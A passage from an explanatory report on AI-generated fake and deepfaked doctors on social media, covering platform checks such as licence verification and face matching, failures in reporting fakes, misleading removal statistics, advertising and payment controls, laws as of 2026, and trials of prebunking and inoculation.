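Few patients will look up a cardiologist in a medical register before they watch her video. A platform could make that check once for everyone who sees the account. It could also search uploads for copied faces, take fakes down and refuse to sell advertising to the people who make them. These measures would not rely on the judgment of viewers, who are poor at recognising synthetic doctors and often keep some belief in a fake even after a warning.

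### Checking a licence

YouTube checks the licences of health professionals who apply to its health programme. An application has four steps:

1. A doctor, nurse, psychologist, family therapist or clinical social worker applies and agrees to a set of principles on sharing health information.
2. LegitScript, an outside company, checks that the applicant has a licence in the country concerned.
3. YouTube checks the channel. It must deal mainly with health, have no active penalties, and have either 1,500 hours of public viewing in the past year or 1.5 million views of short videos in the past 90 days.
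4. YouTube decides in about one to two months, and rechecks accepted channels from time to time.

When YouTube opened the scheme to individual professionals in 2022, it said that accepted channels would carry a panel identifying the person as a licensed professional, and that their videos would appear in a health section of the search results.

Many real doctors cannot get the panel. Individuals can apply in only ten countries, which do not include New Zealand, Australia or Spain. Pharmacists and dietitians are not on the list of eligible professions. The requirement of 1,500 hours of viewing also shuts out small channels, since it equals 9,000 people watching a ten-minute video to the end. A family doctor who films advice for her own patients may never reach that. The invented surgeon Dr Claire Whitmore has millions of views and probably would, so the licence check is the main thing that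 would stop her from getting the panel.

But Dr Whitmore's creators can go on presenting her as a surgeon without applying for the panel. Most real doctors lack it too, so viewers can infer very little from its absence.

None of the experiments on source credibility tested such a panel. In Li and colleagues' experiment, "Dr." raised trust but profile text had no significant effect, so viewers may pay more attention to a title that anyone can type than to a panel that only a licensed professional can get. Placement in search results may matter more, because it changes what people see whether or not they notice the panel, but it doesn't help people who find fake doctors through recommendations.

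Under a compulsory check, the platform would ask every account that uses a medical title for proof of a licence, and remove the title if none arrived. In the impostor model described earlier, losing the title reduces an impostor's influence more than losing half their posts, but this result depends on a doubtful assumption about untitled senders.

Some accounts that might need such a check would be easy to find. Maldita.es found a Facebook account named "Dra Barbara" whose profile picture gave her name as "Dr K. Smith". Others would be harder to identify, because vets and historians also call themselves "Dr". A licence number alone would not be enough, because many countries publish their medical registers and an operator could copy the number of the doctor whose face they had stolen. The platform would need to match the licence to an identity document and a live picture of the person who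 controls the account.

Operators could respond by calling their characters healers or grandmothers, as some of the 232 Facebook accounts already do, but they would then lose the doctor's title, which the credential check protects.

### Matching a face

YouTube also has a tool, called likeness detection, that searches new uploads for the faces of people who ask it to. It first tested the tool with well-known creators in 2025 and began opening it to every adult with a channel in May 2026, although not in all countries.

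The owner or manager of a YouTube channel agrees to a biometric search and submits a government identity document and a short selfie video. Software turns the selfie into a template, a mathematical description of the face, then compares each new upload with it once and lists any matches. The person can then ask YouTube to remove a video on privacy grounds, file a copyright complaint or leave the video online. YouTube says it will not remove everything and takes parody and satire into account.

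*Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that since August a match can also lead to a claim that blocks the video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds: that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that nobody altered it or made it with AI, or that the person does not appear in it. An AI label is no defence, because Google says a label does not give permission to use a likeness. A claim does not count as a strike against the channel, so the uploader may lose the video but keep the audience.

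Individual complaints cannot stop removed deepfakes from returning under new names. Automatic scanning helps because it checks each new upload, whatever name the account uses. The British television doctor Hilary Jones hired an investigator to track deepfakes of himself in 2024, and complained that when platforms removed them, "they just pop up the next day under a different name", NDTV reported.

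YouTube's AI face detection tool does not scan videos that were already online, and it looks only for people who have enrolled, which requires a YouTube channel. Duncan Selbie, the former health agency chief whom a TikTok account deepfaked eight times, does not use social media. YouTube also rejects privacy complaints that people file for coworkers or employees, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*, so a hospital cannot complain for its staff. However, a channel's managers and editors can act for any manager who has enrolled, so a hospital could make its cardiologist a manager of its channel and let its press office deal with the matches.

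Doctors often won't be able to claim copyright either, because deepfake makers favour conference talks and podcasts, and the organiser or podcaster usually owns those recordings.

Reports differ on how YouTube's likeness detection uses voice. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, described voice in September as an additional layer that makes matches more accurate. Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, wrote that voice would come later. If voice only supports a face match, a cloned voice over stock pictures would still go undetected.

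Other platforms offer less. In July 2026 TikTok was testing a similar tool with some US creators, who verify their identity through an outside company, Jumio. According to Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes*, TikTok then searches AI-generated content for the creator's likeness. If it searches only content it has already recognised as AI-made, the tool will miss many fakes, because TikTok labelled only about a third of the uploads in Indicator's audits.

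Meta uses face matching mainly to catch fraudulent advertisements. When it already suspects that an advertisement is a scam and shows a public figure, it compares the face with public figures' profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram, according to its *Testing new ways to combat scams*. A separate Meta announcement, *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024), says that the company protects nearly 500,000 public figures, who have to opt in if they live in the UK or the EU, and that user reports of such advertisements fell by 22%. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) adds that wider use of the technology more than doubled the number of these advertisements Meta could detect and remove.

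These are Meta's own figures, and they cover celebrities of every kind. The method works only if Meta already suspects the advertisement and the person shown is a public figure with a profile picture. Many deepfaked doctors are specialists whom only their colleagues and patients would recognise, so Meta may not count them as public figures.

Face-matching tools cannot find an invented AI doctor, because there is no enrolled person to compare the face with. This leaves a large gap. In *Fake AI doctors used to promote one-star antifungal treatment*, Summers found dozens of Facebook advertisements in October 2026 with AI-generated medical professionals recommending an antifungal gel pen. A month earlier, in *Fake surgeons target those in pain with Facebook ads*, Driver described an international network of pages that credited a joint treatment to a local surgeon. The New Zealand version named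 an Auckland surgeon who does not exist.

In these cases, a platform would have to look for other signs, such as the same script or shop link under several doctors' names. Meta (2026) says its newer systems analyse text, images and context together and can detect misleading biographies. It describes them as a defence against impersonation of celebrities, public figures or brands, but an invented surgeon impersonates none of these.

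### Two doctors who tried to report a fake

David Taylor-Robinson, the children's doctor who appeared in the "thermometer leg" video, found out about it from a colleague. Full Fact reconstructed what happened next:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | A colleague emails Taylor-Robinson to ask whether he knows that he is on TikTok |
| After that | His university reports the videos, and TikTok finds no violation |
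| A couple of days after he and his children also report them | TikTok says the videos break its rules and stops recommending them, but leaves them online |
| 24 September | Full Fact writes to TikTok about the account |
| After that | TikTok bans the account permanently and blames a moderating error for the delay |

At least 44 days passed between the colleague's email and the ban. eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation* reports that TikTok at first judged some of the videos acceptable and others not, and that Taylor-Robinson called the process "a faff". He had the support of a university press office, a health charity and a fact-checking organisation, and a doctor without that help might have given up after TikTok's first answer.

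Delay matters because most videos attract their viewers early. The following illustration shows what share of a video's eventual views a platform prevents by removing it after a given time, if daily views fall by half every week or every 30 days:

| Removed after | Views prevented (halving every week) | Views prevented (halving every 30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 82% | 95% |
| 7 days | 50% | 85% |
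| 14 days | 25% | 72% |
| 44 days | 1% | 36% |

If interest in a video fades within weeks, removing it after 44 days prevents few views. The effect in this case is unknown, because nobody outside TikTok can see how many of the video's views came after the first complaint, and TikTok had by then stopped recommending it.

In early May 2026, a member of the public sent the New Zealand eye surgeon Divya Perumal a link to the fake news interview described earlier, in which she also seemed to call her profession a cartel. She told the police, the online safety organisation Netsafe, two professional bodies and the company that hosted the seller's website. She also tried to tell Meta, whose platforms were running the advertisement.

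Meta's form asked for the address of a Facebook post, but the advertisement had none. "I'm not able to register it as a scam," she told McRoberts, in *Deepfake eye scam a 'public safety risk'*. The advertisement was a "dark ad", which is shown only to people the advertiser chooses and does not appear on a public page. Clicking on it leads straight to an outside website.

Perumal suspects that the advertiser targeted elderly New Zealanders with eye disease. She and her colleagues, who were best placed to recognise the fake, were therefore among the least likely to see it. A month later she had still not persuaded Meta to remove it, according to *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video* (Jones, 2026). She wants a dedicated reporting tool for clinicians and urges colleagues to send each other screenshots of anything suspicious.

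When Full Fact reported other doctor deepfakes, TikTok removed the posts it was told about. Google left a YouTube account online and labelled its videos as altered or synthetic. Meta said that it removes harmful misinformation, but Full Fact could see no action against the accounts it had reported. Pelley reported in September 2026 that Canada still had no clear way to get such videos taken down.

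### What a 98% removal rate leaves out

Science Feedback found 18 accounts with AI-made doctors in a few hours. TikTok then gave it figures suggesting that complaints are hardly ever needed. TikTok said that it took down 99.3% of the content it removed in the third quarter of 2025, which includes most of the Taylor-Robinson affair, before anyone reported it. For harmful misinformation, the figure was more than 98%.

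The two findings do not contradict each other, because the rate is a share of what TikTok removed:

proactive rate = videos removed before any report ÷ all videos removed

Videos that the platform never removed do not appear anywhere in this calculation. Consider three invented platforms, each with 10,000 fake-doctor videos:

| Platform | Removed before a report | Removed after a report | Still online | Proactive rate | Share of fakes removed |
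|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 9,702 | 198 | 100 | 98% | 99% |
| Careless | 980 | 20 | 9,000 | 98% | 10% |
| Careless, and rejects every report | 980 | 0 | 9,020 | 100% | 9.8% |

The first two platforms report the same rate, although one has removed ten times as many fakes as the other. The third reports a perfect rate because it ignores complaints. TikTok wrongly told Taylor-Robinson's university that it had found no violation, and the videos could not lower the rate until TikTok removed them.

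The rate also doesn't measure how quickly a platform acts. If a moderator removes a video after a million views but before anyone has reported it, the removal counts as proactive. To find out what a platform misses, researchers need to draw a random sample of what users see and check it, as Science Feedback did for several topics in its European study.

Meta's figures have similar weaknesses. Meta says it removed more than 134 million scam advertisements in 2025, but that figure does not show how many ran. It also says that user reports about scam advertisements fell by more than half in 15 months, which could mean that there were fewer scams or that people had stopped reporting them. Users had a reason to stop. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* describes internal documents in which Meta found that in 2023 it had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports.

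### Advertisers, banks and commissions

Platforms have more control over advertisements than over ordinary posts, because they can ask who the advertiser is before they accept payment. The fake advertisement with the surgeon Karan Rajan ran on TikTok under the name "Healthy Life UK", according to EBU Spotlight, and viewers could not tell from that name who had paid for it. Verified company records would give investigators somebody to pursue and make it harder for a banned seller to return the next day.

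Knowing the advertiser's identity would not have stopped the largest known case, though. Kilo, whose diet app ran advertisements with invented doctors, is a registered company with published accounts. Checking the doctor would be more effective. The platform could refuse any health advertisement that shows a doctor unless the advertiser supplied a licence number, which an invented doctor would not have, and proof of consent, which a deepfaked doctor would not have given.

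Similarly, the American Medical Association's policy framework would require advertisers and digital health companies to verify authorisation before using a physician's identity in health marketing.

Stricter checks would cost platforms money. Advertising brought in 97.6% of Meta's revenue in 2025, according to Jones. Reuters journalists obtained documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day, and it charged some suspected scam advertisers higher prices. This reporting, summarised in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, covers scams of every kind.

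According to Platformer's account of the same documents, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from high-risk advertisements, such as those that falsely claim to represent a brand or a public figure. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, which is less than 4% of the high-risk income. Meta told Reuters that 0.15% was not a hard limit. In *Social media platforms are failing to block dubious health ads*, the consumer organisation Which? describes advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that impersonate doctors and claim false endorsements from medical bodies.

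Banks can sometimes stop a sale that the platform has let through. An elderly woman with end-stage glaucoma tried to buy the product in the fake Perumal advertisement, but her bank declined the payment. Perumal knew of no patient who had managed to buy it. But the seller then asked patients to send their card details directly and told them it had reserved the item for a limited time.

A card company can also refund the buyer. Beth Holland, an American with a painful disorder of fat tissue, paid $300 for a cream that a deepfake of her own doctor recommended on Facebook. Her card company treated the purchase as fraud and refunded her, SmarterArticles reports. Refunds help buyers who realise they were cheated, but many will not realise it, or will blame themselves.

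Operators who earn commission depend on the seller to pay them. A supplement company can use the referral codes that track sales to identify the person behind a deepfake that brings in customers, and withhold the commission. Even a company as small as Wellness Nest says it is could do this by reviewing the videos before paying commission on them. Marketplaces could also intervene, since Maldita.es traced two of the Facebook accounts to a supplement sold on Amazon for €29.59.

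Operators can get round any one of these checks. Full Fact found online guides to earning money with deepfakes, which included advice on avoiding detection by platforms. A new face costs almost nothing, but setting up a new bank account, company registration and approved shop takes time. Checks on these may therefore slow operators down more than removing individual videos does. They have no effect on accounts that rely on payments for views, which only the platform can stop.

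### Laws and professional rules in December 2026

In spring 2026, the American Medical Association published its framework, a non-binding proposal that sets out seven principles for lawmakers, platforms, hospitals and AI companies. Under these principles, a doctor's name, face and voice would be protected interests that an employer could not pass on. Consent to AI use would have to be specific and revocable, and blanket media releases would not count. Platforms would need a fast way to take down health deepfakes and would have to prohibit AI-generated content from using health professional titles.

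Only that last rule clearly covers invented AI doctors. Read literally, it would also apply to a clinic's own video with its doctor's cloned voice, which the consent principle allows. Henry reports in *Deepfake "doctors" are a problem* that the association does see legitimate uses, so lawmakers would need to reconcile the two rules.

The framework also says that doctors should not bear the burden of ongoing monitoring and enforcement. Current tools leave much of this work to doctors, who have to enrol on each platform, submit an identity document and review every match. The association wants a federal agency that could investigate, seek penalties and publish a yearly report on how well platforms take down fakes. The report could provide the figures that the proactive rate leaves out.

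The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, already has some of these powers. It can act against sellers who deceive buyers, including with endorsements from doctors who do not exist or never gave them. Its 2024 rule against impersonation makes penalties easier to obtain but covers only the impersonation of businesses and government bodies. The commission proposed extending it to individuals the same year. Neither power is much use against sellers who operate abroad or whom the commission cannot find.

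Congress is considering a broader measure, the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) puts the maximum liability for platforms at $750,000 per work. The bill cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in June, and AMA chief executive John Whyte urged Congress to pass it, but it had not become law by mid-November. The Take It Down Act of 2025 already requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request, but federal law sets no such deadline for deepfakes that impersonate doctors.

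States have moved faster on advertising. New York has required ads to label AI-generated performers since June, according to WDBO's *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). California's governor signed a similar law in September, according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). In May, Axios reported that California was also debating an explicit ban on doctor deepfakes. In July, Hawaii's governor signed a law on digital imitations of a person's voice, face or likeness, according to Maui News' *Gov. Green signs bills targeting 'deepfakes'* (2026).

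The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let anyone report illegal content, give a reasoned decision and hear complaints about that decision, but it sets no fixed deadline. It expects a report to include the content's exact address but also accepts other identifying details, so a European doctor in Perumal's position would have a stronger case against a form that accepts only the address. National law can also help. A Berlin court ruled in August 2025 that cloning a voice with AI without permission violates personality rights, PPC Land reports.

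An older EU rule may be more useful against supplement sellers. The 2006 regulation on nutrition and health claims bans health claims for foods, including supplements, that refer to an individual doctor's recommendation. The ban applies whether or not the doctor is real, so a platform could reject the advertisement without proving that AI was used. Great Britain kept the rule after it left the EU.

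Since March 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required platforms to reduce illegal content, including fraud, and to take it down quickly once they know about it. A separate duty covers paid fraudulent advertisements and applies only to large services that the regulator, Ofcom, puts on a list.

| Measure | Status | Could it cover an invented AI doctor? |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association framework | Proposal, published spring 2026 | Yes, through the ban on titles |
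| Federal Trade Commission's powers over deceptive sellers | In force | Yes, if the doctor helps to sell something |
| NO FAKES Act | Bill, cleared a Senate committee in June 2026 | No, because no real person's likeness is involved |
| New York disclosure law | In force since June 2026 | Yes, in advertisements |
| California disclosure law | Signed September 2026 | Yes, in advertisements |
| California ban on doctor deepfakes | Under debate in May 2026 | Probably not |
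| Hawaii deepfake law | Signed July 2026 | Probably not |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Yes, if the content is illegal |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force for illegal posts since March 2025 | Yes, if the post is fraudulent |

Courts can also act in individual cases. SmarterArticles reports that in October 2026 the Delhi High Court permanently barred social media accounts from using the name, image, voice and likeness of the heart surgeon Devi Shetty in deepfakes that sold fake cures. An earlier order in the case required Meta and Google to remove the videos and disclose who was behind the accounts. Disclosure tells doctors whom to sue, but few can afford to take companies as large as Meta and Google to court.

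### Speech, satire and privacy

Several senators worried that the NO FAKES Act might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, although they expected to resolve this before a full vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The concern is reasonable, because a platform that risks $750,000 by leaving up a video and nothing by removing it will remove doubtful cases, including a comedian's impression of a television doctor or an edited clip that criticises one. Doctors who give bad advice in public might also use likeness complaints to have criticism of them removed.

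Narrow definitions would reduce this risk. The American Medical Association's proposed ban, for example, would cover only content likely to mislead a reasonable patient, which would exclude an obvious joke. YouTube's dispute rules also allow for parody and the public interest, but the uploader has to object, and a small channel may not bother.

The speech objection is weaker for advertisements, because US courts do not protect misleading advertising. The advertising industry argued that California's disclosure law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", but an AI-generated presenter who describes a personal experience of a product is misleading by nature. An official at the National Advertising Division, the US industry's own watchdog, makes the same point in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), since an avatar cannot have used a product or felt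 its benefits. An invented doctor likewise cannot have treated the patients she talks about.

Face matching also raises a privacy problem. TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool* calls it counterintuitive that people must hand over a government identity document to protect their identity. YouTube keeps the selfie video, legal name and face template for up to three years after the person last signs in, and its software also scans the faces of everyone else in the videos, including children. YouTube says it discards the other faces immediately and deletes an enrolled person's template when they leave.

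Without the identity check, the maker of a deepfake could enrol as the doctor and ask YouTube to take down the doctor's real videos.

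## Inoculation beforehand and correction afterwards

Some fake doctors will get past all of the platforms' checks. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prepare viewers beforehand (prebunking) and to correct false beliefs afterwards (debunking).

### A weakened dose

The most studied form of prebunking is inoculation. The American psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in 1961 in experiments with college students. According to *Pre Bunking and Debunking* (2025), he was interested in "cultural truisms", beliefs that almost everyone in a society holds and nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after meals. Someone who has never heard an argument against brushing has no answer ready for one. McGuire and his colleague Papageorgis found that people resisted persuasion particularly well if they had already seen a weak version of the opposing argument together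 with its refutation.

An inoculation message has three parts: a forewarning that someone may try to mislead people, a weakened example of how, too feeble or silly to convince anyone, and a refutation that explains what is wrong with the example. The idea is modeled on a vaccine, which exposes the body to a harmless form of a virus so that it learns to fight the real one. A warning shown with a deepfake is only a forewarning, and it applies only to that video.

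*When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes issue-specific inoculation, which prepares people for one known false claim, from technique-based inoculation, which prepares them for a method of persuasion. An issue-specific message might explain that coconut water does not dissolve kidney stones, and why a doctor on Instagram might say it does. Whoever writes the message has to know the claim in advance, and an operator can switch from coconut water to celery juice in minutes. A technique-based message would explain how sellers use fake doctors. It could cover claims nobody has made yet, but viewers have to recognise the technique themselves.

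### A short lesson on fake experts

Teaching people about fake experts predates AI-made doctors. In 2017, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tested it with a petition that made scientists seem divided over global warming. Thousands of people with science degrees had signed it, but few were climate scientists. Some participants first read how the tobacco industry had used the same trick. The petition made supporters of free markets less likely to accept that people are warming the planet, but reading about the tobacco industry first cancelled that effect. The signers were real people with qualifications in the wrong field, so it was useful to ask what kind of scientists they were.

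Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, turned the lesson into a 90-second cartoon. In it, Dr Trusmi, who has a "GhD in cashology" from the University of Multilevel Marketing, hands out business and health advice. The narrator explains that "expert" is not a protected term, and that people fake credentials to make money, get on television or pursue political goals. The cartoon ends with advice to check the evidence and each expert's credentials, and not to rely on one expert's credentials.

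A version for fake doctors could fit into a minute:

1. Forewarning: "People who sell health products may try to win your trust by showing you a doctor."
2. Weakened example: "Meet Professor Snooze of the Institute of Pillow Medicine. She says your pillow is poisoning you. Luckily, hers is half price until midnight."
3. Refutation: "Anyone can type 'Dr' in front of a name, and AI can put a white coat on a face that does not exist or copy the face of a real doctor. Even a real professor would need evidence that the pillow works."
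4. What to do: "Before you buy, take or stop taking anything, ask your own doctor or a pharmacist."
5. A caution: "Many real doctors give good advice online. A white coat does not make the advice false either."

### Two recent trials

Biddlestone and colleagues tested their cartoon on 1,583 people in the UK. Each person watched a cartoon about fake experts, conspiracy theories, polarisation (setting groups against each other) or, as a control, freezer burn. Everyone then rated how manipulative 12 social media posts were, from 1 to 7. Some posts used one of the three techniques, and others covered the same subjects plainly.

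People who had watched the fake-expert cartoon rated fake-expert posts 0.21 standard deviations more manipulative than the control group did. But they were no better at telling those posts from the plain versions (a difference of 0.02). Their ratings of the plain versions must have risen too, although that rise was not significant on its own. They also became more suspicious of plain posts on the other two subjects, by 0.22 and 0.28 standard deviations. Oddly, the cartoon about polarisation did make people better at telling fake-expert posts from plain ones.

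An additional analysis that treated each post separately did find a small gain from the fake-expert cartoon (p = 0.045), so the result is not entirely settled. The study is still the most direct test of such a lesson, and it gives little reason to expect a large benefit. Participants rated manipulation in posts written by the researchers, straight after seeing the cartoon, so the test does not show what people would believe about a talking fake doctor a week later.

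Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught a much longer lesson. They used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages. Appeals to authority appeared in about 65% of the claims, as often as appeals to emotion, so it makes sense to teach people about borrowed authority.

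In July 2026 the researchers divided 749 American adults, recruited through Prolific, into five groups. The first got a full briefing that described 13 categories of strategies, had people practise on three claims, and reminded them that a persuasive style does not show that a claim is false. The second group read only the description of the strategies, and the third read only the reminder. The fourth got an accuracy prompt, which asks people to consider whether a claim is accurate, and the fifth got no briefing. Each person then rated 20 claims about recent events from 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true, and the other 13 were false and written by AI.

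| Claims | Gain in discernment from the full briefing, compared with none | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.23 points | Not significant (p = 0.39) |
| On unfamiliar topics | 0.42 points | 0.03 to 0.80 |
| On familiar topics | 0.04 points | −0.43 to 0.50 |

The average gain was too small to distinguish from chance. By another measure, the probability that a participant would rate a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one rose from 76% to 80% with the briefing, which was only just statistically significant. The gain on unfamiliar topics is more encouraging, since few viewers know much about the treatments that fake doctors recommend. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, so it may have affected their answers.

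Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, between 5.08 and 5.09. This is the best evidence that a lesson on persuasion doesn't have to make people cynical. But 15% of the people assigned to a strategy briefing dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, and those who stayed may have been more motivated. Guo and colleagues did not measure sharing or test anyone again later.

They also gave the briefings to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which answered as 50 simulated Americans. Its discernment rose by 1.29 points, more than five times the 0.23-point gain among people. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at telling true from false claims when it got the strategies without the reminder, because it began to doubt true ones. These results matter to a platform that wants software to screen posts, but they are not evidence of how patients would respond. The gap between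 the two gains shows how poorly simulated people can represent real ones.

### Better judgement or more distrust

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation in general improves judgement or only makes people more suspicious. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that affect whether someone accepts a claim: how well they can tell true from false, their threshold for calling any claim false, and their tendency to accept whatever fits their existing views. Critics of inoculation say it changes only the threshold.

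The dispute began with a reanalysis of existing experiments on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games in which players spread misinformation to learn its tricks. *Go Viral!* is about COVID-19. The reanalysis, *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023) by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, found that when the true and false news items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart, only more likely to answer "false" to all news. Stafford reports in *Helping people spot misinformation* that an independent 2024 experiment by Hoes and colleagues also found more scepticism without better discrimination.

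Earlier that decade, the evidence had seemed to favour inoculation. A meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20. If inoculation only made people suspicious, it should have lowered the credibility of real information too.

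Supporters of inoculation replied to the critics with a larger analysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news. They did not change people's threshold for judging news unreliable, which the analysis measured separately.

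Stafford finds the reply impressive but points out that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to recognise, more experiments like them would not remove it. Another team reached the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that combines 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation, like media literacy training, made people stricter but not more accurate. Paying people for correct answers did improve their accuracy.

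The two sides can be reconciled if the result depends on what else the lesson includes. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which inoculation against emotional language improved discernment only when combined with an accuracy prompt, and their own briefing included a reminder not to treat style as proof. The caution at the end of the sample lesson above serves the same purpose. It is only a guess that such a caution would have improved the fake-expert cartoon's results.

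### Lessons in a real feed

Most of these participants knew they were in a study and judged one post after another. A person scrolling through Instagram has to remember the lesson without a prompt. Wang, Phillips and colleagues call this the transfer problem in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (2025), and tested it in four experiments with 3,832 people. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed that paused partway for a video about emotionally manipulative language. Researchers had already used the same video successfully elsewhere.

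The video made no clear difference to what people liked or shared when the feed contained real tweets. It also didn't reduce sharing when the researchers filled the feed with invented posts that used several manipulation techniques. Sharing of manipulative posts fell, by 0.16 standard deviations, only when the feed contained no manipulation except the kind the video had described. An ordinary feed, in which a fake surgeon appears among unrelated posts, is much more like the feeds in which the video didn't help.

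*Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) provides some contrary evidence. In the study, 2,430 people in the UK saw real misinformation posts on a simulated platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than tags marking them as false did.

On real platforms, researchers have mostly measured whether people can recognise a manipulation technique when asked. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports that short video advertisements improved recognition in a study of 22,632 YouTube users. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* describes a larger campaign that showed 375,597 British Instagram users a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. In a quiz, people who had seen the video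 were 21 percentage points better than others at spotting manipulation in a headline, and the benefit lasted five months. But only 806 people answered the quiz, and Google's Jigsaw unit paid for the study.

Changes in behaviour have been harder to find. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran two advertising campaigns on Twitter, now X, aimed at 967,640 users. Afterwards, both the inoculated and control groups posted much the same things as before. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the links posted by each group led to unreliable websites.

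This does not prove that the video failed, because only about 7.5% of the people targeted saw it. If it had reduced sharing by 0.16 standard deviations among those who saw it, as in Wang's most favourable experiment, the average reduction among everyone targeted would have been only 0.012, which is easy to miss. The researchers also found that counting posts over different periods could produce significant results in opposite directions, which is a reason for caution about reports of successful field trials.

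Estimates of how long the benefit lasts differ just as widely. An earlier experiment that Roozenbeek and colleagues cite found that the ability to recognise emotional manipulation faded within 48 hours of watching the same video. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) attributes the decline to fading memory, and Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises research in which reminders extended the effect. A health service would probably therefore need to repeat its lesson, while followers of a fake doctor's channel get a new video every few days.

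None of these trials measured whether people bought a product or stopped taking a medicine. The 2023 meta-analysis did not find a significant effect even on people's intention to share misinformation.

### A real doctor with a real licence

A lesson on fake experts teaches people to check credentials, which helps them spot an invented surgeon but not a deepfake of a real doctor, whose credentials are real. Janis, the woman in Adelaide who ordered a supplement after seeing a deepfake of the diabetes specialist Jonathan Shaw, had looked him up before ordering.

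The table compares habits that a lesson could teach. It shows what each would reveal if the viewer carried it out correctly.

| Habit | Invented AI doctor selling a false cure | Doctor deepfake selling a false cure | Real doctor making a mistaken claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the doctor's licence | Exposes the fake | Finds a genuine licence, which may increase trust | Finds a genuine licence |
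| Look for flaws in the video | Misses many good fakes | Misses many good fakes | Finds nothing |
| Ask the doctor's hospital whether the video is genuine | Finds no such doctor | Exposes the fake | Confirms that it is genuine |
| Confirm the advice with an independent medical source | Exposes the claim | Exposes the claim | Exposes the claim |

Checking the advice against an independent source is the only habit in the table that works in every column, because it does not depend on who is speaking or how the video was made. It also gives the right answer when a clinic uses a cloned voice, with consent, to give sound advice, since the independent source will agree.

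The source has to be independent, unlike the invented doctors who agreed with one another in the articles behind Kilo's advertisements. Searching TikTok is no safer, as the breast cancer searches described earlier showed. A better choice would be a pharmacist, a family doctor or a national health service's website, reached by typing its address. People who distrust official medicine may reject all three, and some patients have no doctor they can easily ask.

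None of the trials described here tested whether teaching this habit protects people from a doctor deepfake. Biddlestone and colleagues used a cartoon to advise viewers to check the evidence as well as the credentials, but they did not test the two pieces of advice separately or include deepfakes in their posts. Lee and Hameleers' cold-water experiment gives a reason for doubt, since the video seemed to make people who cared most about cancer prevention less willing to check the claim than the text did.

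A small study offers indirect support for focusing on the advice instead of the speaker. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) asked 99 Polish students to rate one of three AI-written conversations about exercise and mental health. Students who were more aware of the limits of their own health knowledge found the two pseudoscientific conversations less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but rated the accurate one about the same as other students did. They were no better at recognising that the text was AI-written. Only 33 students read each conversation. The researchers also did not teach students this awareness, so the study does not show that a lesson could produce the same pattern.

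### What a correction leaves behind

Many people will find out that a doctor was fake only after watching the video. Even if they accept the correction, they may keep relying on what they learned from it. Psychologists call this the **continued influence effect**. In an experiment from the 1990s, people read about a warehouse fire and were told that a cupboard had contained paint and gas cylinders. Later they read that the cupboard had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint when asked why there had been so much smoke.

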